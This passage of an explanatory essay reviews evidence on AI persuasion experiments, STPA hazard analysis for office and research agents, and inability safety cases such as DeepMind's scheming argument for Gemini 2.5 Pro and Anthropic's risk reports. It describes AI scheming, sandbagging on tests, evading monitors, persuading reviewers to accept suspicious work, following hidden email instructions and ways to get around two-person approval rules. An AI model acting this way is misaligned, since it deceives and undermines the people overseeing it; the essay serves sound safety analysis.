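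In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten quiz questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, and they paid human persuaders more if they succeeded.

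People working alone answered 70 per cent of questions correctly. When a persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62 per cent with a paid human and 55 per cent with Claude. Claude therefore reduced accuracy by about twice as much, although most answers were still correct. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform the first study's human persuaders overall, but it misled people more often.

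Claude's lead over the humans in how often people followed their advice also shrank, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less afterwards, but the same experience with a human made no difference. This is mildly reassuring about long contact, but only if the persuader keeps making claims that people can tell are false.

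Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
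|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

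The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. A firm could restrict its own agent in the same way without understanding the agent's arguments. But the restriction reduced the effect by only about four points, and an agent that argues as well as a coached debating champion could still talk somebody into a bad contract.

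Five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

Whether persuasion fades matters less if the reader acts at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later, but the first donation had already been made. Similarly, a lease can take effect even if the manager who signed it later regrets it.

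Commitments larger than 21 pence are harder to test ethically, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, came closer to testing one by asking people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a neutral chat.

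Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other method but had the smallest effect on signing, which it raised by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. A safety test that measured only opinions could therefore rank a system as weak when it is good at getting people to act. An agent might not need to change a manager's mind if the manager is already inclined to sign.

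Counting manipulative phrases isn't a reliable substitute either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. On public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when only given a hidden goal. Telling it to manipulate did not make it more persuasive. Results also differed between policy, finance and health, and people in India nearly always responded differently from people in the other two countries, so a limit estimated for one topic and country may not hold for another.

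### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

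The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted about 21 per cent of votes and the hidden campaign about 1 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. But users who gave it more chances weren't persuaded more, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

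Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be subtle and didn't train it specially to persuade, so a determined company might make a more persuasive one. An office agent would also have less trouble finding chances to influence its readers, because they have asked it about suppliers and contracts, subjects on which its advice could cost the firm money.

Long contact may change more than opinions on one issue. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Those with personalized models came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. But a manager might work with an office agent for months or years, and none of these experiments covers a relationship that long in which the reader has real authority.

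### What an average doesn't cap

An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved ten points, or that nine people in ten didn't move and the tenth went from complete opposition to complete support. The second case is much worse for a firm if the tenth person can approve payments. The researchers also assigned readers to the AI at random, so the results don't show what happens when a system can look for the most receptive person at the firm.

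In the quiz, individuals followed Claude's advice on anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of questions. This hints at how much people vary, but each person answered only ten questions, so luck explains a good part of the range. A clerk whom the agent asks to send £50,000 to a new account also has much more reason to check than someone who loses nothing by changing an opinion.

The evidence as a whole can be read as showing that AI persuasion is ordinary and measurable. The models work mostly by giving people many claims quickly, and most of the effect wears off. Making models bigger increases their persuasiveness only slowly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues projected that a hundred times more computing power would add 3.2 points, and they also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. The models tested against debaters and canvassers in 2025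 and 2026 moved opinion by about 13 points, not much more than the 11.8 points for the best GPT-4o in the earlier experiments, although the issues were different.

AI persuasion has also been hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that it may be hard to turn the ability to persuade into real influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

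These experiments are good evidence about today's models when they talk to strangers about politics, but much weaker evidence about a more capable system. A change in training improved the newer GPT-4o more than a hundredfold increase in computing power was projected to, much as a new search method transformed the chess engine that starts without a queen. Nobody can predict the next such improvement from a trend line. The experiments also tested strategies that researchers already knew about, while the argument about smarter agents concerns strategies that people haven't thought of.

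The lack of visible persuasion by AI systems is reassuring only about the kinds people would notice. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could catch a biased chatbot by asking it the same questions over time and comparing its answers. That should work against a campaign aimed at millions of voters, but it would work badly against a single letter to one manager, because there may be nothing to compare the letter with.

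### One persuaded reader or two

A firm that can't limit how persuasive its agent is can still change how many people the agent has to persuade. Suppose 1,000 people read the agent's letters, any one of them could approve a harmful payment, and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading each of them. If the readers decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this chance.

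If the firm instead sorts the readers into 500 fixed pairs and requires both members of a pair to agree, the chance of persuading both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance of persuading at least one of the 500 pairs is then about 0.05 per cent, more than a thousand times lower than before.

The rule is much weaker if the two decisions aren't independent, and they often won't be, since both people may read the same clever letter or the second may trust the first one's signature. It's also much weaker if the agent can use any two people it manages to persuade, rather than a particular pair. The last column shows what happens if the agent becomes ten times as likely to persuade each reader.

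| Who must approve | Chance of a harmful payment if each reader's chance is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reader | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Both members of a fixed pair, deciding independently | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Both members of a fixed pair, where persuading one gives a 50% chance of persuading the other | 22% | 92% |
| Any two readers | 26% | Over 99.9% |

Even in the best case, the risk under the two-person rule rises about a hundredfold when the agent gets ten times better at persuading people, while a 500-dollar spending limit stays at 500 dollars. The rule therefore makes harm less likely but doesn't cap it, and the firm would have to reconsider the rule after every upgrade.

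The firm can make the second person more independent, though, by having software choose them instead of the agent or the first reader. The second person can also decide from the original invoice and a phone call to the supplier, without reading anything the agent wrote.

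## How complete experts' lists of hazards are

Requiring two people to approve a payment protects the firm against a harm somebody has already thought of. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use formal methods to identify others before a system goes into service. A firm could use the same methods on an AI agent, but it would need to know how much the resulting lists tend to leave out.

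The older methods mostly look for parts that break. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts take each component in turn and work out how it could fail and what would follow. In *fault tree analysis*, they start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. But a system can also do damage while every part works as designed. If the office agent copies salaries into the newsletter folder and the mailing program sends them to every customer, neither program has malfunctioned.

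### Looking for failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method that covers accidents like this one. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives instructions for using it on real systems. Analysts treat a system as controllers (people or programs that give commands) and the processes they control. A controller chooses its commands based on its picture of the process, which comes partly from feedback and may be wrong.

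Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold, producing a false touchdown signal while the lander is still in the air. The computer registers a landing and turns off the thruster, so the lander crashes.

The method has four stages, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies to advanced AI:

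1. *Losses.* Analysts list the outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid. They also list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in the worst circumstances.
2. *Control structure.* They draw a diagram of who or what can give commands to what, and which feedback comes back.
3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each command, they consider whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.
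4. *Loss scenarios.* They work out why each unsafe control action might happen.

Suppose a manager can let the office agent read shared folders, so that its letters can draw on the firm's files. The firm wants to avoid leaks and costly mistakes. In the diagram, the manager opens and closes folders, the agent reads them and writes drafts, and a clerk sends the drafts. A settings page gives the manager feedback by showing which folders are open. The staff can now work through the command "open a folder":

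| What goes wrong with the command | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The manager doesn't open the folder with the new price list | The agent quotes last year's prices |
| Wrongly given | The manager opens a folder that also contains salaries | A letter reveals someone's pay |
| Mistimed | The manager opens a folder before a colleague has removed a customer's bank details | A letter reveals the details |
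| Wrong duration | The folder stays open for months after the task, and someone saves a list of planned redundancies in it | A letter reveals the plans |

The staff would then consider why the manager in the last row might leave the folder open. Perhaps the manager thinks access expires by itself, or never looks at the settings page. The colleague who saves the list may not know that the agent can read the folder. The firm can fix all of these problems, for example by making access expire automatically or labelling the folder.

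The staff can do this without working out why the agent would mention redundancies in a letter. It might misunderstand its task, follow instructions hidden in an email, or try to gain something in a negotiation. The method is useful to a weaker party because it relies on the staff's understanding of their own folders and habits, which they know better than the agent does. The four headings also cover nearly every case, because the manager either opens the folder or doesn't, and the command can hardly go wrong except in its content, timing or duration.

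### What analysts have found in AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

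To anticipate such leaks, Doshi and colleagues started from what matters to each person the agent affects, such as privacy or prompt notice of changes, and counted each violation of these values as a loss. They then wrote rules for separate software to enforce. One rule blocked any email containing details its recipient should not see, and another required the agent to email every attendee after changing an event. They had a program search every sequence of steps, up to a set length, in a simplified model of the agent. The program found leaks without the rules but none with them.

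The blocking rule caps one kind of harm, whatever the agent is trying to do, so a list of hazards can help people find harms to cap. But the rule works only if someone has labelled the private details correctly, and the result covers only the three tools in the model.

Mylius analysed a harder case, in which an AI company uses an agent for research but doesn't know whether it can trust the agent with its code. Some of the scenarios involve ordinary organisational trouble. Staff notice a leak but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish the work. A command to reset the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing confirms whether it worked. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human reviewer to accept suspicious work.

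An earlier sketch of a safety case for the same situation didn't state all these causes explicitly, although it didn't aim to be exhaustive. Mylius also found that leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Without one, Mylius argues, a developer can't be very confident that a safety case covers every significant hazard.

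Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts think of ways AI could undermine each part of a control loop. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They concentrate on one simple control structure and don't fully address systems that have several agents, improve themselves, or lack a single controller. They leave open whether the approach would work for a superintelligence.

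*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. In one scenario, staff stop the agent too late because their decision procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. A second method, for studying how safeguards weaken through everyday use, revealed other problems. For example, a company might upgrade its agent overnight while its monitoring software is still calibrated to the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may also confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

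Most managers would recognise these hazards as soon as someone pointed them out. The method helps because someone has to go through every command, including the boring ones. But these analysts worked from invented or reconstructed cases, so their results don't show what share of the hazards in a real deployment they would have found.

### Hazards outside the diagram

Analysts who use STPA can't examine a command that is missing from their diagram. If the staff forget the mailing program, the newsletter folder looks like a harmless place to keep documents. A stronger system makes this problem worse because it may find a way of acting that nobody thought to draw. For instance, the designers of the evolutionary search that turned transistors into a radio would hardly have included a radio in a diagram of a clock circuit.

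Analysts can even overlook hazards from their own tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that when people use language models to help with STPA, they analyse an aircraft or an infusion pump, but not the software doing the analysis. Adding that software to the diagram revealed new hazards. Someone could tamper with the description of the aircraft to steer the analysis, or the software could email a report that still contained errors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* used language models to suggest scenarios, and warns that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

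The first and last stages of STPA can also be incomplete. If analysts don't list damage to a supplier as a loss, they won't look for what could cause it. A command can go wrong in only a few basic ways, but the reasons a manager might give a bad one have no obvious limit. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly so that analysts can check them for gaps.

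### Comparing teams and methods

The best test of a hazard list would be to compare it with the accidents that happen over the system's lifetime. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers more often compare methods with each other. A pilot at Google came closer to this test. According to Google's account, which Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's systems. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many incidents the engineers would have failed to prevent.

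Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups and had them use FMEA, fault trees and STPA to analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. The experiment is good evidence that the method affects what beginners find. It doesn't show what share of the real dangers the students found with any method, and trained analysts might do better with all three.

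Professionals also miss hazards. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports on seminars and workshops for 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Using STPA, participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using older methods had overlooked. The earlier lists were therefore incomplete, and the new ones may be too. Thomas helped develop STPA, and a fresh team might have found some of the flaws with any method.

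It's unclear how far two teams using STPA would agree. Thomas reports that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* predicts that different analysts will draw different diagrams and find different hazards, because every stage requires judgement. The NRC's staff pointed out that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence, and that the agency had no criteria for judging it.

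The NRC has run stricter tests of a related skill, predicting how nuclear plant operators will perform in an emergency. In an international study, teams using different methods predicted how well crews would perform particular actions, including nine that follow a burst tube in a steam generator. Independent experts then compared the predictions with what real crews did in a simulator. If only one team uses each method, nobody can tell whether a bad prediction comes from the method or the team, so a later US study had several teams apply each one. The NRC has since helped develop a new method, partly to reduce the differences between analysts. In both studies, the teams made predictions about actions that somebody had already chosen, which is easier than naming the dangers in the first place.

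Two teams can roughly estimate how many hazards they have both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both teams missed about ten. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

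This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams with similar training tend to miss the same hazards, and neither list is likely to include a route that only a much better planner would think of.

### Which kinds of harm the lists cover

A list can also leave out whole kinds of harm. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compared existing lists in *The AI Risk Repository* (2026) to see how common this is. They screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records their searches returned, using software to help judge when further screening was unlikely to find much more. After adding documents that experts recommended, they had 74 documents and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They sorted most of these risks into 24 groups, such as fraud and manipulation, leaks of private information, and environmental harm.

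The average framework covered 8 of the 24 groups, and coverage ranged from 1 group to 20. Only 7 per cent of frameworks covered risks from several AI agents interacting, a gap that matters to any firm whose agents read each other's work.

The one-third figure is partly unfair to the frameworks, since many dealt with only one type of AI, such as language models. A firm with an office agent can also reasonably leave some groups out. But the figure is also generous, because a framework can cover fraud by mentioning it once, without naming most of the ways to commit it. And the 24 groups come from existing lists, so the figure doesn't account for harms that nobody has written about. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that weren't in English or were about a single industry, and they didn't rate how likely or severe the risks are.

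They suggest using the 24 groups as a checklist when designing a system, which should help a firm notice a kind of harm that other people already know about. However, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford warn in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) that general checklists may narrow people's ideas of what could go wrong, because such lists often leave out differences between technologies and between the people affected.

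### Expectations and outcomes

Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had begun to require statements about possible harms. Some researchers considered only war or mass disaster, or treated harm as something that happens to companies. Others left the problem to whoever would use their work. One paper said that if its method failed, "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". The statements show that experts on a technology can easily overlook the people it affects, but they are weak evidence about trained hazard analysts, because the researchers who wrote them had little practice in hazard analysis.

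In 2022 OpenAI described how people had misused its early language models. It had designed its first safeguards mainly around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content, but then had to deal with misuses that had been less prominent in its assessments, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had foreseen that people would use its models to write harmful text, but not which kinds would need so much of its attention.

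For comparison, a report on collectSPACE, a space history site, says that Space Shuttle managers originally put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA's safety office later estimated that the chance had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. The last of those 25 flights ended in the Challenger disaster of January 1986.

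| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle per flight | Implied chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Engineers | About 1 in 100 | 22% |
| NASA's later study | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

The managers had foreseen the kind of harm, since everyone knew that a shuttle could crash. But if the later study is right, they underestimated its probability on the early flights by a factor of about 11,000, and the engineers' estimate was also far too low for those flights. The engineers' estimate was much closer to the loss rate over the whole program, in which NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

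That study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flights to recalculate the risks with hindsight, so its figures are not a count of accidents. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the difference could easily be luck, but even one loss is very hard to reconcile with the managers' estimate.

A firm installing a new kind of agent is like NASA on its first flights, because many of the hazards have not yet appeared. Specialists in spaceflight safety therefore recommend leaving a margin between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable risk. Records of incidents with AI agents can later help a firm correct its estimate.

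### Listing the ways AI could end humanity

Nobody can check a list of routes to human extinction against past cases. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, nevertheless tried in October 2026 to set out the main possibilities. They distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They then describe eight classes of pathway:

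- dependence on critical infrastructure
- instability from cyberattacks
- military escalation
- biological and chemical misuse
- economic and logistical disruption
- information and political destabilisation
- concentration of power
- combinations of several failures

Sienicki and Sienicki say these classes overlap and are "not predictions or an exhaustive classification". They describe their work as a failure-mode analysis, but they don't carry out a standard FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), score the pathways or estimate the probability of extinction. They define what an evaluation has missed as all the relevant behaviours minus those it has adequately assessed, but add that nobody can count the missed behaviours because nobody knows the full set of relevant ones.

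The hazard classes in experts' lists are broad enough to cover many unforeseen events, but a class like "military escalation" is too broad to help anyone decide which system to disconnect.

Experts cover more hazards by breaking a disaster into steps. A harmful process has to affect the real world, spread widely, escape attempts to stop it and cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. People must then fail to preserve or rebuild what matters. Preventing a step that a pathway needs blocks that pathway, even if nobody foresaw how it would begin. But another pathway may avoid the step, and people could also lose their influence gradually without any catastrophe.

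Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability that a catastrophe happens and leads to at least one of the three permanent outcomes as *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three once it has happened. In an invented example, if *p* is 1 per cent and *Q* is 90 per cent, the result is 0.1 per cent. Raising *Q* to 99 per cent would cut it to 0.01 per cent. Preparing for recovery could therefore reduce the danger from many pathways at once, including some that nobody has listed.

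Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so even a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need another mechanism to kill everyone. This is a good reason not to treat every large disaster as a route to extinction, but it doesn't rule out a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

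## A developer's argument that its model could not cause severe harm, and its review

An inability argument rests on the model lacking an ability, which blocks a necessary step to severe harm. If a developer correctly names an ability that every severe harm would require, and testing shows that the model lacks it, then the model can't cause severe harm by any route, so nobody has to list the routes.

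This suits people who are less capable than the model. Staff who can't predict its plans may still be able to test whether it can do one particular thing, and they don't have to find out its goals.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out the arithmetic. By "scheming" they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They write the probability that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome as the product of three factors:

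- the chance that the system can scheme
- the chance that it will scheme, if it can
- the chance that its scheming causes an unacceptable outcome, if it does scheme

No factor can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest factor. If a developer can show that the chance that the system can scheme is at most 1 in 1,000, the total risk from scheming is also at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the other factors are. This limits the probability of one kind of disaster but not its size, and it doesn't cover harm the system causes by mistake.

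Developers can instead argue that the last factor is small, either because a scheming model couldn't do unacceptable harm even if nobody tried to stop it, or because their safeguards would stop it. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought developers couldn't yet confidently justify many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a May 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The argument concerns two abilities. *Stealth* is the ability to act without overseers noticing. *Situational awareness* is knowledge of one's own situation, such as being an AI model that people are monitoring, together with the ability to use that knowledge. In logical form, the argument is:

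1. To cause severe harm through hidden misaligned aims, the model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks that stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore the model can't cause severe harm through hidden misaligned aims.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. DeepMind also appears to have a margin for error, because it tested for both abilities and its argument requires the model to lack only one.

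To support the first premise, DeepMind cited earlier research on situational awareness and compared the model with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

DeepMind supported the second premise with tests. Five covered stealth, such as whether the model could do something forbidden without leaving evidence, get past a monitoring program or influence a person's decision. Another eleven covered situational awareness, mostly by checking whether an agent would notice and use facts about its own set-up. In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model had not reached any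 of the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework and was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

### What the outside reviewers found

In April 2026, six outside researchers published a review of this argument, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop. In this method, reviewers separate an argument into claims, reasoning and evidence, then look for "defeaters", meaning doubts that could change the conclusion.

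The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating a clear claim, designing thoughtful tests and making them public. They also found it unusually open about weaknesses in its argument. DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters they list. They say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

Several of those gaps concern what DeepMind was claiming:

- *Severe harm.* DeepMind's paper didn't define it. In other work, DeepMind had described severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was more than a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident.
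- *Deployment.* DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but not whether this meant its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Nor did it specify which tools the model would have or who would oversee it.
- *Period of validity.* DeepMind informally limited the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. Meanwhile, developers try to improve planning and situational awareness because they make a model more useful.

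The scope of DeepMind's claim was also unclear. A diagram said that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which seems to include accidents and misuse. The text discusses only harm through scheming, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that DeepMind meant to cover only risks from misalignment. DeepMind can't fairly be faulted for leaving out other dangers, but someone who read only the diagram could easily think the model was safe in general.

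The most serious objection concerns the first premise. The reviewers cite faulty software updates at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, in which ordinary errors caused enormous losses without anyone hiding anything. Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million falls below the reviewers' own threshold, but CrowdStrike's outage clearly exceeds it and is enough on its own to refute the premise.

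Neither accident involved scheming, but both undermine DeepMind's reason for requiring the stealth of a top human. If an employee's honest mistake can pass review and cost billions, a misaligned model could submit a similar change on purpose, and that change would only have to look as innocent as the mistake did.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that the model needs both abilities to cause severe harm. A model with little situational awareness might learn what it needs from its instructions, its saved notes or the results its tools return. A model with little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that both are missing, and a mistake about either one would undermine its argument.

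The eleven awareness tests were weaker evidence than eleven separate tests would be, because nine of them depended on whether the model would realise that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. In one stealth test, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without detection, which counts slightly against DeepMind's claim. DeepMind had warned that its comparisons with humans were noisy.

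The reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks the tested skills, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind mostly tested the language model alone, but the reviewers' sketch of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and people.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". This is a problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model that understood its situation well enough might see a reason to fail them. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but didn't rule it out.

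Some of the criticism depends on what the argument was for. The reviewers held the argument to the standard for a decision to deploy a dangerous system, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or published it as research. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which is a good way to counter a developer's optimism but produces a one-sided list of problems. They claim only that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

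DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review includes no reply from the company.

### When the necessary condition isn't necessary

The office agent makes the logical problem easier to see. Suppose the staff argue that the agent can't lose the firm's money unless it can make a payment. They take away its means of payment and have it attempt 10,000 purchases. Every one fails, so they conclude that the agent can't lose the firm's money.

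| How the firm could lose money | Must the agent be able to pay? | Do the tests rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys something useless | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk pays the wrong account because of an error in a draft | No | No |
| A customer accepts a price that the agent set far too low | No | No |

The reasoning is valid and the tests are excellent, but the conclusion is false because the agent can lose money without paying anyone. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious loss is 1 per cent from the agent's purchases and 2 per cent from its letters, or about 3 per cent altogether. Taking away its means of payment reduces this to 2 per cent. Another million test purchases would not reduce it further, because the remaining risk comes from the letters, which the tests don't examine.

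So the staff need a good reason to think that the condition is necessary. Checking that every route to harm requires it would take a complete list of routes, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Sometimes known rules provide the reason instead, as in chess, where a player with only a king cannot checkmate. But nobody has comparable rules for what a model can do inside a large company.

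Developers could choose a broader condition, such as being able to affect anything outside the computer the model runs on. Harm much more plausibly requires this ability, but every useful model has it. It is easier to show that the model fails a narrower condition, such as matching the stealth of a top human, but harder to show that severe harm requires it.

### How such arguments stand in late 2026

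Inability arguments also get weaker as models improve. This is clearest in the risk reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The reports cover misaligned actions that a model takes by itself, such as undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Anthropic's report | Most capable model covered | What Anthropic argued the model couldn't do, or probably couldn't | Anthropic's estimate of this risk |
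|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Carry out long, complex tasks reliably without detection | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Undermine the tests of its alignment | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Act covertly and reliably enough | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | An internal model called "Model 2" | Evade oversight well | Low |

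In its 2025 report, Anthropic could still argue that the risk was low partly because of what the model was bad at. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly for the same reason. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 still had a section on the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment".

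By April 2026, Anthropic could no longer make most of this argument. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) said that Mythos Preview might be capable of every task that the listed routes to harm require, if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic also could not rule out any of the routes solely because the model's tools and permissions were limited, since employees were already using it widely as an agent.

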